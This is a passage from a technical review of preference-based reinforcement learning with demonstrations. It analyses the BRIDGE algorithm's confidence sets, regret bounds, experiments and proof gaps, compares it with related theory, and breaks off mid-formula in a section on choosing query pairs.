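The squared Hellinger distance is therefore the probability that an episode reaches a state where the two policies disagree. Suppose two policies for a delivery robot differ only when a trolley blocks the corridor: one then goes left and the other right. If the robot meets a trolley in 4% of episodes, the squared distance is 0.04 and the distance is 0.2. The distance would be 0.1 if the robot met a trolley in 1% of episodes, and 0.5 if it met one in 25% of them.

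A computer can calculate this probability one step at a time. It starts with the probability of each starting state and uses the dynamics to calculate the probabilities for the next step. At each step, it drops the probability of any state where the policies disagree. The probability left after the last step is the chance that the policies agree throughout the episode, and one minus that is the squared distance.

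Measuring a policy's distance from the clone requires knowing only where the clone's own actions lead, because the computer stops following an episode when the two first disagree. Missing data on other actions therefore do no harm. The distance also doesn't depend on what happens after the disagreement, so a policy that turns left around the trolley is exactly as far from the clone as one that drives into it.

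Disagreements in states that neither policy reaches don't affect the distance, but an early disagreement counts fully. If every episode begins in the same state, a policy that chooses a different first action is at distance 1 from the clone even if it copies the clone everywhere else, so any radius below 1 would rule it out.

A given radius is also stricter in a longer task. Suppose the policies have a 1% chance at each step of entering a state where they disagree. Over 8 steps, they would reach such a state in about 8% of episodes, which gives a distance of 0.28. Over 50 steps, they would reach one in about 40% of episodes, which gives a distance of 0.63.

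This interpretation requires a finite set of actions. With continuous actions, it has the same difficulty as Foster and colleagues' analysis of cloning, and two deterministic controllers for a robot arm would almost always be at distance 1. Randomized controllers avoid this because their possible torques overlap, but the distance between them has no simple interpretation and is hard to calculate.

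### Building the confidence set

With the distance defined, the confidence set is

$$\Pi^{\text{offline}}=\Big\{\pi \;:\; H\big(\pi,\pi^{\text{BC}}\big)\le \text{radius}\Big\}$$

Here π^BC is the cloned policy, and BRIDGE calculates the distance H under the estimated dynamics. The set should contain the expert's policy with a stated probability, such as 95%.

The radius therefore has to allow for every reason why the expert might seem far from the clone. Macuglia and colleagues add up three errors:

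- The clone differs from the expert because it learned from a limited number of demonstrations.
- The estimated dynamics are slightly wrong along the expert's usual route.
- The estimated dynamics are also slightly wrong along the clone's route, which may lead through different states.

All three errors shrink as the number of demonstrations grows, and the radius falls roughly with its square root.

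The error along the clone's route is the hardest to bound, because all the early data come from the expert's route. If the clone often visits a state that the expert rarely visits, it relies on estimates based on little data. The researchers therefore assume that, at each step of the task, every state-action pair the expert ever visits has at least a minimum probability, γ_min, of occurring.

Suppose the clone is within a Hellinger distance of 0.1 of the expert. If γ_min is 0.05, the proof guarantees that the clone visits any of the expert's state-action pairs at most 5 times as often as the expert does. If γ_min is 0.001, the limit rises to 201 times, so the radius has to be larger. An emergency manoeuvre that the expert performs once in a thousand episodes would therefore weaken the guarantee, even though it may be the most valuable part of the recordings.

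Macuglia and colleagues call this assumption mild, and it is weaker than assuming that offline data cover all states and actions, as theorists often do. But a large environment can make γ_min tiny even if the expert does nothing unusual. If the expert is equally likely to be in any of 1,000 states at some step, γ_min is at most 0.001. When states are continuous, as with joint angles, the probability of visiting one exact state is normally zero, so the assumption can't hold as written.

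The proof also compares the clone's visits with the expert's only for pairs that the expert visits. If the clone strays into a state the expert never reached, no recordings show the dynamics there, and a minimum probability for the expert's states doesn't help.

### Learning from the answers

As in DemPref, the learner knows the embedding φ(τ) but not the weights w. After each round, BRIDGE estimates the weights that make the person's answers most likely under the Bradley-Terry model. It also penalises large weights and keeps their overall size below a known limit. Otherwise, a few answers that all favour the same feature could make the estimated weights grow without bound.

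To rank policies, BRIDGE uses φ(π), the average embedding of the trajectories that a policy produces under the estimated dynamics. It also has to know how reliable a predicted difference between two policies is. For this it maintains a matrix V, which records the kinds of difference it has already asked about. If the two queried policies differ by x = φ(π¹) − φ(π²), BRIDGE adds the matrix xxᵀ to V. The uncertainty about a difference x is then

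$$\|x\|_{V^{-1}}=\sqrt{x^{\top}V^{-1}x}$$

Suppose the embedding contains two numbers, progress and clearance, and V starts as the identity matrix. After eight BRIDGE queries comparing policies that differ by 1 in progress and have equal clearance, the uncertainty about a difference of 1 in progress falls from 1 to one third. The uncertainty about the same difference in clearance stays at 1, so another query about progress would be less useful than one about clearance.

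BRIDGE now removes policies that have fallen too far behind. A policy π stays in the set for round t only if the following holds for every rival π′ in the confidence set:

$$\big(\phi(\pi)-\phi(\pi')\big)\cdot w_t+\gamma_t\,\|\phi(\pi)-\phi(\pi')\|_{V_t^{-1}}+B_t(\pi)+B_t(\pi')\;\ge\;0$$

The first term is the policy's estimated lead over the rival, which is negative if the policy is behind. The rest is a margin for error. The multiplier γ_t, which is unrelated to γ_min, makes the margin wide enough for the stated level of confidence. B_t adds an allowance for errors in the estimated dynamics.

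Suppose a policy is 2 points behind a rival. With a multiplier of 1.5, an uncertainty of 1 and allowances of 0.1 for each policy, the margin is 1.7. The policy would still be behind even if all the errors had worked against it, so BRIDGE discards it. BRIDGE would keep the policy if it were only 1.5 points behind.

The allowance for the dynamics depends on how much data BRIDGE has about the places a policy visits:

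$$B_t(\pi)=2\eta\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{h=1}^{H}\min\left(1,\;2\sqrt{\frac{U_h}{D(s_h,a_h)+L_t(s_h,a_h)}}\right)\right]$$

In this formula, H is the number of steps, D and L_t are the same counts as before, η is a bound on the size of the scores, and U_h is a factor that grows slowly with the amount of data. Each step adds at most 2η, and the amount falls with the square root of the number of observations. Below that limit, an action observed 400 times in a given state adds a tenth as much as one observed 4 times. Demonstrations count as observations, so policies that follow the expert's route start with small allowances.

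### Choosing the next pair

If Π_t denotes the policies that are still in the running, BRIDGE chooses the pair

$$(\pi_t^1,\pi_t^2)=\arg\max_{\pi^1,\pi^2\in\Pi_t}\Big\{\gamma_t\,\|\phi(\pi^1)-\phi(\pi^2)\|_{V_t^{-1}}+B_t(\pi^1)+B_t(\pi^2)\Big\}$$

BRIDGE picks the two policies for which the margin for error is widest, so that the answer and the new observations will reduce it the most. The formula for this choice doesn't include the estimated scores, but BRIDGE has already used them to discard the policies that are clearly worse.

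Unfamiliar states and actions increase the allowance B_t, so the formula favours policies that go where BRIDGE has the least data. The confidence set limits how often these policies may depart from the clone's behaviour.

A tight confidence set also restricts what the person can be asked. With a radius of 0.2 and deterministic policies, each policy in the set disagrees with the clone in at most 4% of episodes, so two policies in the set disagree with each other in at most 8%. In most comparisons, the person would see two trajectories that differ only because of chance events in the environment. These comparisons can still provide evidence about the weights, since one trajectory may happen to have more clearance, but they don't test the policies' different choices. The restriction limits the regret from a poor query, but it can also make the query less informative.

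The paper is inconsistent about where the trajectories come from. The main version of the algorithm samples both from the estimated dynamics, so the person could be judging two simulated attempts. But BRIDGE then updates its counts, which requires real transitions. A move with an estimated success rate of 75% will succeed in about 75% of simulations, whatever the true rate is. Adding those results to the counts would make BRIDGE more confident in the estimate without making it more accurate.

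A simplified version in the paper, for known dynamics, takes its trajectories from the true environment, and the main version presumably must too. On a physical robot, this means moving the arm rather than just showing a person an animation.

### What the guarantee assumes

According to the paper's regret theorem, more demonstrations reduce the regret of the online stage for a fixed number of rounds. The theorem depends on the minimum probability γ_min and on assumptions about the expert, the score and the answers.

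The most demanding assumption is that the expert's policy is optimal. The confidence set is built to contain the policy that produced the demonstrations, whether or not that policy is optimal. It is guaranteed to contain the best policy only if the expert's policy is the best by the standards of the person who answers the queries. If an operator who values speed records the demonstrations and a colleague who values caution judges the attempts, the policy the colleague would like best may lie outside the set.

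BRIDGE needs comparisons even if the expert is optimal, because it doesn't have the expert's policy, only a limited number of recordings and an imperfect clone. The comparisons help it find the expert's policy among those that resemble the clone. In theory, then, BRIDGE uses preferences to correct imitation errors, whereas in the Atari experiments people's answers could help a learner perform much better than the expert.

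The theorem also requires the expert's policy and the true dynamics to be among the candidates the learner considers. The person's score must be a weighted sum of features the learner already knows, and the answers must follow the Bradley-Terry model. If the person cares about noise and no feature in the embedding measures it, BRIDGE can't learn that preference, however many answers it gets.

### Four experiments

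Macuglia and colleagues tested BRIDGE in two small environments, where they could follow the theory fairly closely, and on two simulated robots, where they had to change much of the algorithm.

| Environment | Task | Demonstrations | Steps per attempt | Candidate policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarMDP | Move between 5 states, where 30% of moves lead to a random other state | 2 | 8 | All 1,024 deterministic policies |
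| Gridworld | Cross a 4 × 4 grid to a goal while avoiding a penalty area | 10 | 10 | A random sample of 500,000 policies |
| Reacher | Move the tip of a two-jointed arm to a random target | 20 | 50 | The clone and noisy copies of it |
| Ant | Walk forward on four legs without flipping over | 30 | 100 | The clone and noisy copies of it |

The experts were computer programs. In the small worlds, the researchers calculated the optimal policy, and for the robots they trained an expert on the true reward. They chose Ant because cloning quickly gives a policy that walks well but occasionally fails catastrophically, and removing the last of those failures would take many more demonstrations.

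One baseline was the cloned policy by itself, trained with the log loss that Foster and colleagues analysed. The other was an online preference algorithm from *Dueling RL*, a 2023 paper by Aadirupa Saha, Aldo Pacchiano and Jonathan Lee, on which BRIDGE's online stage is based. Neither had a public implementation, so Macuglia and colleagues wrote their own.

BRIDGE had lower cumulative regret than both baselines in all four environments. In StarMDP and Reacher, the two environments for which the paper plots the number of remaining candidates, that number also fell faster with BRIDGE than with the online baseline. The paper presents these results only as curves, so it is hard to tell exactly how many answers BRIDGE saved. According to the captions, each curve is an average over 20 runs with different random seeds, but the appendix gives 30 runs for the small worlds. The paper is also inconsistent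 about whether a move in Gridworld succeeds 80% or 90% of the time.

### How far the experiments test the theory

In every environment, the learners chose from a fixed list of policies and never trained a new one during the comparisons. In the Atari work, by contrast, the policy kept training while people answered. A learner can do no better than the best policy on its list, so the results depend heavily on how the researchers made the lists.

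StarMDP is the clearest test because the list contains every deterministic policy. Gridworld, with 16 squares and 5 actions, has about 150 billion such policies, and the researchers drew 500,000 of them at random. They say this sample almost certainly includes some policies that are close to optimal. BRIDGE's confidence set kept fewer than 50 of the 500,000. In a separate Gridworld test, 10 clean demonstrations left 99.9% of the policies in the set, so the two experiments must have differed in some way that the paper doesn't explain.

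The Gridworld baseline wasn't purely online either. Its list consisted of BRIDGE's confidence set plus enough random policies to bring the total to 1,000, so its best candidates came from the demonstrations. The experiment measures how much more slowly a learner finds a good policy when at least 950 random ones are mixed in. Searching this list may be easier for the baseline than searching 1,000 random policies, which might include no good ones. The experiment doesn't measure how BRIDGE would compare with a learner that starts from nothing and improves its own policy.

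For the robots, the researchers made candidate policies by adding random noise to the parameters of the cloned policy. A little noise gave policies close to the clone, some of which they expected to be better, and a lot of noise gave policies ranging from decent to useless. The online baseline searched the same candidates without BRIDGE's filter, so its candidates also came from the demonstrations.

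Macuglia and colleagues deliberately left out most of the useless policies that a random sample would contain. They argue that both algorithms can easily recognise such policies, so including them would only add computing time. If this is right, it somewhat weakens the case for using the confidence set to save human answers, because a few answers would be enough to exclude these policies without it. The set could still keep a physical robot from trying them.

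The filter itself was also different for the robots. The researchers found the Hellinger distance too difficult to compute there and used the distance between average embeddings:

$$\|\phi(\pi)-\phi(\pi^{\text{BC}})\|_2<\text{radius}$$

A small Hellinger distance between two policies limits how far apart their average embeddings can be, but policies with nearly identical average embeddings can still behave very differently. If no trajectory's embedding is longer than B, two policies at a Hellinger distance of 0.2 have average embeddings at most about 0.57B apart, compared with a largest possible gap of 2B. In the main robot experiments, the embedding was the average of all states and actions. An arm that jerks left and then equally hard to the right has the same average torque as an arm that applies no torque. The theorem also doesn't determine what the radius should be.

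The robot version changed two more parts of the algorithm. It had no estimated dynamics, so it made no allowance for errors in them. It also compared the policy that currently looked best with a random one from the remaining candidates, instead of choosing the most uncertain pair. The researchers tried three ways of choosing pairs, including one based purely on uncertainty, and all performed similarly. They kept the comparison with a random policy because it did slightly better. The robot experiments therefore provide evidence for filtering candidates by similarity to a clone, but very little for the formula that selects the pairs.

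The preference answers were easier to learn from than a person's would be, because they came from the environment's true reward. On the robot tasks, they always favored the trajectory with the higher reward, whereas the Bradley-Terry model predicts that answers will often favor the lower-reward trajectory when the two rewards are close. The program also asked for 10 answers about each pair of policies on these tasks before choosing the next pair, so 200 rounds used 2,000 answers.

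### What the regret curves leave out

The theoretical regret in each round depends on both policies the learner runs, but the curves count only how far the policy that currently looks best falls short of the expert. Suppose the expert scores 10, the policy that currently looks best scores 9, and the random policy it is compared with scores 3. The round adds 4 to the theoretical regret, the average of the shortfalls of 1 and 7, but only 1 to the regret on the curve.

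This makes the curves a reasonable measure of which policy the learner would deploy if training stopped at that point. They don't count the poor attempts it made while finding that policy, which are what make online learning difficult on a real machine. A learner with a wide range of candidates would probably have higher regret under the theoretical definition, because the policies randomly chosen for comparison would often be poor. The published comparison may therefore understate BRIDGE's advantage in regret, but the paper doesn't provide the numbers to check.

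The curves also leave out many trials. In theory, BRIDGE calculates each policy's average embedding from the estimated dynamics. In the experiments, the researchers instead ran each candidate in the true environment, 100 times in the small worlds and 200 times on the simulated robots. In Gridworld, that comes to 5,000 episodes for 50 candidates and 100,000 for the baseline's 1,000. These runs are easy to do in a simulator and need no human answers. On a physical robot, they would undo much of the benefit of using demonstrations to avoid risky trials.

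### The choice of embedding

The researchers also ran BRIDGE and the online baseline on Reacher with three embeddings. The true reward in Reacher depends on the distance between the arm's tip and the target, with a penalty for large torques.

| Embedding | What it contains | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Close to the reward | The average squared distance to the target and the average squared size of the torques | Much the best |
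| Average state and action | The average of each of the 10 observations and 2 torques | Slower and less accurate |
| Final state | The 10 observations at the end of the attempt | Slightly worse again for BRIDGE |

The two general-purpose embeddings can't represent the penalty for large torques. An arm that alternates between torques of +1 and −1 has the same average torque as an arm that applies none, 0, but its average squared torque is 1 instead of 0. If two policies differ only in this respect, a learner that uses the average embedding must score them equally. Macuglia and colleagues say that such a learner can't be expected to settle on the best policy from comparisons alone, because it may be left with several candidates it can't distinguish.

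The main Reacher experiment used the average of states and actions as the embedding, which broke the assumption that the person's score is a weighted sum of the embedding. BRIDGE still did better than both baselines, which suggests that it can work when the score is only approximately linear.

But such a large difference between embeddings is awkward for a method intended for tasks where nobody can write down a reward. The researchers built the best embedding by hand to approximate the reward, using the squared distance to the target and the squared size of the torques, so the learner mainly had to learn how to weigh the two. Knowing which quantities matter in a task is already a large part of specifying a reward. Someone without that knowledge would have to use a general-purpose embedding, and more comparisons may not make up for what it leaves out.

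## How many queries do demonstrations save in theory?

Macuglia and colleagues prove an upper limit on BRIDGE's regret that falls as the number of demonstrations grows. With high probability, the total regret after n demonstrations and T queries is at most of the order of

$$\sqrt{T\,\log\left(1+\frac{T}{n}\right)}+\sqrt{\frac{T}{n\,\gamma_{\min}}}$$

As before, γ_min is the smallest nonzero probability that the expert visits a given state-action pair at a given step. The first term covers uncertainty about the person's preferences, and the second uncertainty about the environment. "Of the order of" leaves out constants, some logarithms, and factors for the numbers of states, actions, steps and features.

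Demonstrations lower the regret, but in the long run it still grows roughly with the square root of T, as it does for algorithms that learn from comparisons alone. For a fixed number of queries, the regret bound approaches zero as n grows.

### Why a smaller set of policies lowers regret

The argument is simplest when the dynamics are known. BRIDGE discards a policy once it is estimated to be worse than another by more than the pair's margin of error. Any remaining policy is therefore estimated to be worse than the best one by at most one margin, and that estimate can be off by at most one more. Since BRIDGE always queries the pair with the widest margin, a round's regret is at most twice that pair's margin. The total regret is therefore small if the sum of these margins is small.

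The policies in the confidence set have similar average embeddings, so the margins are small from the start. But a query about two similar policies also gives the learner less information, so its uncertainty lasts longer. The following calculation shows both effects for a single feature. The matrix V (BRIDGE's record of past queries) starts at 1, and the two policies in each query differ by either 1 or 0.1.

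| Queries | Sum of uncertainties, difference of 1 | Sum of uncertainties, difference of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 18.6 | 8.3 |
| 10,000 | 199 | 181 |

With 100 queries, making the differences ten times smaller cuts the total by more than half. With 10,000 queries, it cuts the total by only 9%, because by then the learner has measured the larger differences very precisely. A small confidence set therefore helps most when there are few queries relative to demonstrations.

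The general proof bounds the sum of the squared uncertainties:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\|x_t\|_{V_t^{-1}}^2\;\le\;2d\,\log\left(1+\frac{\sum_t\|x_t\|_2^2}{d\lambda}\right)$$

Here x_t is the difference between the two average embeddings in round t, d is the number of features and λ is the starting value of V. Without demonstrations, each difference could be as large as the embeddings allow, so the sum inside the logarithm grows in proportion to T. In BRIDGE, each squared difference shrinks in proportion to 1/n, so the sum grows only as T/n. A sum of T numbers is at most √T times the square root of the sum of their squares, which gives the first term of the regret bound.

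### What a demonstration is worth

The paper doesn't translate the bound into numbers of queries. For a rough illustration, take the first term alone, set every hidden constant to 1, and ask when the average regret per query falls to 0.05. The condition is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(1+T/n)}{T}}=0.05$$

This takes about 2,150 queries with 10 demonstrations, 930 with 100, and 220 with 300. With 400, the average is below the target from the first query because the expression never exceeds 1/√n. The corresponding bound without demonstrations has log(1 + T) in place of log(1 + T/n) and requires about 3,230 queries.

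The first 10 demonstrations therefore save about 108 queries each. The next 90 save about 13 each, and the 200 after that save fewer than 4 each. Just before 400, another demonstration still saves about 2. The cheapest combination depends on how the price of a demonstration compares with these savings:

| Price of a demonstration, in comparisons | Cheapest combination | Total cost, in comparisons |
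|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 demonstrations, no queries | 400 |
| 10 | 55 demonstrations, about 1,270 queries | about 1,820 |
| 125 | 4 demonstrations, about 2,590 queries | about 3,090 |

This calculation favours collecting only demonstrations if each one takes no longer than 2 comparisons. The Atari annotators answered about 750 queries an hour, so a ten-minute recording takes as long as 125 comparisons. Recording a few seconds of robot arm movement might take closer to 10 comparisons' worth of time, if the operator can control the arm well.

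These numbers show how the trade-off works, but they are not suitable for planning a project. This calculation sets the multiplier to 1, but it is very large in the full theorem. With two features, 1,000 queries, 90% confidence, and embeddings and weights of length at most 1, one component of the multiplier is already about 116. The number of queries needed grows roughly with the square of the multiplier, so the guarantee could require more than 10,000 times as many queries as calculated here.

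### What the second term adds

The second term depends on the expert's rarest actions. The next table shows how many queries are needed to reach the same target when both terms are included, again with constants set to 1.

| Demonstrations | First term only | Both terms, γ_min = 0.05 | Both terms, γ_min = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,150 | 6,250 | 67,300 |
| 100 | 930 | 1,900 | 11,400 |
| 300 | 220 | 770 | 4,950 |
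| 400 | 0 | 510 | 3,900 |

With γ_min at 0.001, the expert may do something important in only one episode in a thousand. Ten demonstrations have about a 1% chance of including it, so they provide very little information about what happens next when it is needed. Even 400 demonstrations would probably miss it. The second term also makes demonstrations more valuable, since increasing their number from 10 to 100 now saves about 56,000 queries instead of 1,200.

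### Gaps between the theorem and its proofs

The paper's appendix first proves a version of the result for known dynamics, but the last line of the proof mistakenly drops a factor of √T. The proof starts correctly, with the √T needed to get from a sum of squares to a plain sum. The last line then presents the square root of the bound on the sum of squares as a bound on the plain sum.

The earlier example with one feature shows that the √T factor is necessary. When the policies differ by 1, the uncertainties add up to 18.6 over 100 queries, but the formula without √T gives an upper bound of 3.0. Over 10,000 queries, they add up to 199, but the bound is only 4.3.

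This matters because Macuglia and colleagues use the faulty result to describe three regimes. They conclude that regret can stay constant once there are enough demonstrations, and that otherwise it eventually grows only with the square root of log T. With the missing factor restored, the regimes are:

| Queries compared with demonstrations | Regret growth in the paper | Corrected growth |
|---|---|---|
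| Few | √T | T, with a slope that shrinks as 1/√n |
| Similar | Constant | √T |
| Many | √(log T) | √(T log T) |

The claim of constant regret is therefore unsupported, and it remains in the second public version of the paper. The mistake doesn't affect the main theorem, which covers unknown dynamics, because its proof uses a separate argument that keeps the √T.

However, the full statement of the main theorem, in the appendix, includes terms that shrink much more slowly with n than those in the main text. One puts T/√n inside the logarithm, where the main text has T/n. Another, outside the logarithm, shrinks only as one over the fourth root of n. Once demonstrations are plentiful, halving the full bound takes 16 times as many, whereas the main text implies 4 times as many.

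If the logarithm contained T/√n and all other factors were still set to 1, a learner with 100 demonstrations would need about 2,150 queries, as many as the earlier calculation gave for 10 demonstrations. With 400 demonstrations, it would need about 1,800 queries instead of none. Eliminating the queries would take 160,000 demonstrations.

### How small is the guaranteed set?

All of these savings depend on a confidence set that is small enough to exclude something. The theorem gives its radius as

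$$u+v+v\sqrt{H+\frac{2uH}{\gamma_{\min}}},\qquad u=\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt n},\quad v=\frac{\beta}{\sqrt n}$$

where H is the number of steps and, for confidence 1 − δ,

$$\alpha=\sqrt{4|S|\log\frac{2|A|}{\delta}},\qquad \beta=\sqrt{4|S|^2|A|\log\frac{2nH}{\delta}}$$

|S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. The first part, u, allows for errors in the clone. The rest allows for errors in the estimated dynamics.

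In a world the size of the paper's Gridworld, with 16 states, 5 actions and 10 steps, 1,000 demonstrations at a 90% confidence level give an α of about 17 and a β of about 250. The radius is then more than 33 even without the term that contains γ_min, and about 128 with γ_min at 0.05. But the Hellinger distance between two policies can't exceed 1, so the confidence set contains every policy. The guaranteed radius would fall below 1 only after about 1.8 million demonstrations, even with the most favourable γ_min.

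Most of this comes from the dynamics. The version of the theorem for known dynamics has a much smaller radius:

$$\sqrt{\frac{6|S|\log(|A|/\delta)}{n}}$$

In the same example, it is about 0.61, so the set contains the deterministic policies that disagree with the clone in at most 38% of episodes. That excludes some policies but is not a tight restriction.

The main text overstates the effect. Macuglia and colleagues state there that the average embeddings of any two policies in the set differ by at most 4√2B/√n, where B is the largest length of a trajectory's embedding. With 1,000 demonstrations, that limit would be 0.18B, but the formula leaves out α and β. The known-dynamics proof includes the corresponding factors and gives a limit of 3.5B in this example, which is no restriction because two embeddings can't be more than 2B apart.

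In the Gridworld experiment on the size of the set, the filter kept an average of 99.9% of the policies with 10 clean demonstrations, 58.5% with 40, 28.9% with 80 and 8.0% with 1,000. The theorem's radius would have kept all of them in every case. Even the radius for known dynamics is above 2 with 80 demonstrations, so the researchers must have used a much smaller radius. The results show that a tighter filter can work in practice, but they don't confirm the guarantee, because the theorem doesn't ensure that the smaller set contains the expert's policy.

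### What cloning achieves without any queries

BRIDGE's analysis assumes that the expert is optimal, so the regret of a policy cloned from the demonstrations approaches zero as the number of demonstrations grows, without any queries. BRIDGE's regret does the same, which therefore isn't evidence that combining the two kinds of feedback helps.

Under the bound by Foster, Block and Misra, the clone's average shortfall shrinks as 1/n when the expert is deterministic, so its regret over T episodes is at most of order T/n, ignoring other factors. When demonstrations greatly outnumber queries, the first term of BRIDGE's bound is about T/√n, which is worse.

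The cloning result is easy to derive from the Hellinger distance that BRIDGE uses. The clone can lose reward only in episodes where it disagrees with the expert, and the probability of such an episode is the squared distance, which shrinks as 1/n. BRIDGE's proof uses the unsquared distance, which shrinks only as 1/√n.

With all constants set to 1, cloning reaches an average regret of 0.05 with 20 demonstrations and no queries, whereas under the first term of BRIDGE's bound, queries became unnecessary only at 400 demonstrations. With 20 demonstrations, BRIDGE's bound falls to 0.05 after about 1,800 queries. With 100 demonstrations, cloning's average regret is 0.01, and BRIDGE's bound reaches that level after about 65,000 queries. By this measure, no combination in the earlier cost calculation is cheaper than 20 demonstrations alone unless a demonstration costs more than about 160 comparisons.

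This shows a weakness in the bound more than in the algorithm. If the policies are deterministic and the dynamics known, the proof could use the probability of disagreement instead of its square root, because the average embeddings of two policies that disagree in a fraction q of episodes differ by at most 2Bq. The logarithm would then contain T/n² instead of T/n. With constants of 1, BRIDGE would also need no queries with 20 demonstrations, and about 930 instead of 2,150 with 10 demonstrations.

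Even the existing bound shows one advantage of queries. With a fixed set of demonstrations, the clone repeats the same mistakes in every episode, so its average regret stays constant, while BRIDGE's eventually falls towards zero as it receives more answers. The theory therefore supports asking questions when demonstrations are scarce and the learner will run for a long time, provided the best policy is among the candidates.

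### Using a penalty instead of a fixed radius

*Demonstration-Regularized RL* (2023) analyses a combination of imitation learning and preference-based learning, in which a KL penalty discourages the learner from moving away from the cloned policy. It predates the statement by Macuglia and colleagues that existing theory treats the two separately. The analysis covers learning from observed rewards and learning from comparisons, and it requires the expert to be only close to optimal, within a stated error.

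The KL penalty becomes infinite if the learner takes an action to which the clone gives no probability. To prevent this in a finite world, the method adds 1 to the count of every action. If there are four actions and the expert chose "right" on all 8 visits to a state, the clone chooses "right" with probability 9/12, or 75%, and each of the others with probability 1/12.

With N demonstrations, the KL divergence of the expert from this clone is at most of order |S||A|H/N, ignoring logarithmic factors. A matching lower bound shows that this rate can't be improved by more than such factors. But the full guarantee is also weak in small samples. For the same 16-state world, with 1,000 demonstrations and 90% confidence, it limits the divergence to about 1,165, although the clone's construction already keeps it below 70.

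The penalty saves trials through the following steps:

1. The learner looks for the policy with the highest value after subtracting λ times its KL divergence from the clone.
2. The expert's policy is one of the options, so the solution is worse than the expert by at most λ times the expert's own divergence from the clone, plus any error in solving the problem.
3. More demonstrations reduce this divergence, so the designer can use a larger λ without losing more value.
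4. A larger λ makes the problem easier. Finding a solution within ε of the best penalised value takes at most about H⁵|S|²|A|/(λε) episodes.

To keep the loss from the penalty below ε, λ can be about ε divided by the expert's divergence, so it grows in proportion to εN. Substituting this into the last expression gives a number of episodes proportional to

$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2 N}$$

Without demonstrations, the number of trials scales as 1/ε², where ε is the permitted error. Doubling the demonstrations halves the number of trials, and halving the permitted error quadruples it. The remaining factors multiply to about H⁶|S|³|A|², so the number of trials could still be very large.

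### Trials are not answers

*Demonstration-Regularized RL* gives the same rate for comparisons as for observed rewards, but the rate counts episodes in the environment, not questions to a person. A person first compares pairs of trajectories that the cloned policy generates, and the method fits a reward model to the answers. The learner then explores without asking anything further. The rate counts only these later episodes, so it does not show that doubling the demonstrations halves the number of questions.

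In BRIDGE, each round uses two trajectories and one answer, so simulator time and the number of questions rise together. With the penalty method, a designer could use more simulator time without asking another question. However, all the comparisons are of the clone's behaviour, so they may be of little use for judging what the learner tries later. The 2017 experiments had this problem when all the answers were collected at the start.

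For the number of answers, a more relevant result comes from Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* They analyse a fixed set of trajectories from one policy, with either a score for each complete trajectory or comparisons between pairs. To come within ε of the best policy, their method needs at most of the order of

$$\frac{H^4\,C}{\varepsilon^2}$$

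trajectories, apart from logarithms and, for comparisons, constants that depend on the preference model. C measures coverage. It is the largest ratio, over all steps, states and actions, between how often the best policy visits a state-action pair and how often the data include it. If the best policy takes an action in 50% of episodes and the data contain it in 1%, C is at least 50.

Suppose each step earns a reward between 0 and 1, the task has 10 steps, and the permitted error is 0.5, or 5% of the maximum total reward. With constants set to 1 and perfect coverage (C = 1), the formula gives 40,000 trajectories. If C is 50, it gives 2 million. Demonstrations could lower C by producing a clone that visits the relevant states, but C can't fall below 1 and the 1/ε² factor would remain. In this analysis, demonstrations reduce the number of queries wasted on irrelevant behaviour, but the learner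 still has to infer the reward from the labels.

| Analysis | What it limits | How demonstrations enter |
|---|---|---|
| Macuglia and colleagues | Regret over T rounds, each with two trajectories and one answer | They restrict the candidate policies and improve the estimated dynamics |
| *Demonstration-Regularized RL* | Episodes without labels during exploration | They allow a stronger penalty |
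| Ren and Xie | Trajectories with scores or comparisons, all collected in advance | They don't, but a clone could generate data with better coverage |

### Data from ordinary policies, and lower bounds

The benefits in BRIDGE's theory depend on who provides the recordings. Macuglia and colleagues cite *Policy Finetuning*, a 2021 paper by Tengyang Xie and others, as showing that pre-training on non-expert data gives no statistical improvement when the learner can observe rewards online. They contrast this with their own theorem, in which they prove an advantage for expert data combined with preferences.

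Both the quality of the data and the type of feedback change in that contrast. *Demonstration-Regularized RL* helps to separate them, since it shows that demonstrations from a near-optimal expert reduce the number of trials whether the learner sees rewards or comparisons. The advantage therefore seems to come from knowing that the recordings show good behaviour, not from anything special about preferences.

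All the savings so far come from upper bounds, which show how many queries or trials are enough for a particular algorithm. Only a lower bound can show how many every algorithm needs. Ren and Xie prove one for data with a single score per trajectory, showing that some problems require at least on the order of H⁴/ε² trajectories even when C is at most 2. These problems have two actions and deterministic transitions, so the difficulty comes from compressing H separate rewards into one number, not from exploring or learning the dynamics.

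This lower bound doesn't apply to a learner that also has recordings from an optimal expert, because that learner can copy the expert without any scores. The bound also covers only learning from scores, and the researchers' corresponding result for comparisons is an upper bound. The lower bound therefore doesn't determine the minimum number of queries BRIDGE needs.

Another of their results shows how much more a demonstration can help. When a trajectory succeeds only if every step is right, the number of scored trajectories needed to learn anything useful from a fixed set grows as 2^H in the worst case, even if the set covers each step well. For 30 steps, that is about a billion trajectories. Transitions in these cases are deterministic and every episode starts in the same state, so a learner with one recording of a success could repeat its actions and succeed every time. Montezuma's Revenge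 was a milder case of the same difficulty.

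## How should the comparisons be chosen?

The number of answers a learner needs depends on which pairs it queries, even when the demonstrations stay the same. Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, gave several methods the same recorded trajectories from a simulation of sepsis patients. They counted how many answers each needed to come within 20 points of the best policy on a 100-point scale. One method needed about 642 and another about 225, and they differed mainly in how they chose the pairs.

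### Four pairs to choose from

Suppose a robot arm is learning to carry a cup of coffee to a table. The demonstrations don't show whether the person cares more about speed or steadiness, or whether dropping the cup on the tiles is worse than dropping it on the rug. That leaves four equally plausible reward models. The learner can ask the person to compare one of four pairs. The probabilities in this example are made up.

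| Pair | Chance of preferring the first attempt, under half of the models | Under the other half | Expected information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-identical: two smooth carries a millimetre apart | 50% | 50% | 0 bits |
| Speed: a fast, shaky carry and a slow, steady one | 70% | 30% | 0.12 bits |
| Spill: a clean carry and an equally fast one that spills a little | 99% | 62% | 0.19 bits |
| Drop: a cup dropped on the tiles and one dropped on the rug | 95% | 5% | 0.71 bits |

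The simplest rule is to pick pairs at random, which wastes a quarter of the queries on the near-identical pair. Another rule is to train several reward models on the answers so far and pick the pair for which their predictions differ most. Here that is the drop pair, with a difference of 90 percentage points.

A learner can also calculate how much it expects the answer to reduce its uncertainty about which model is right. If model i gives the first attempt a probability of p_i, the expected information gain over m equally likely models is

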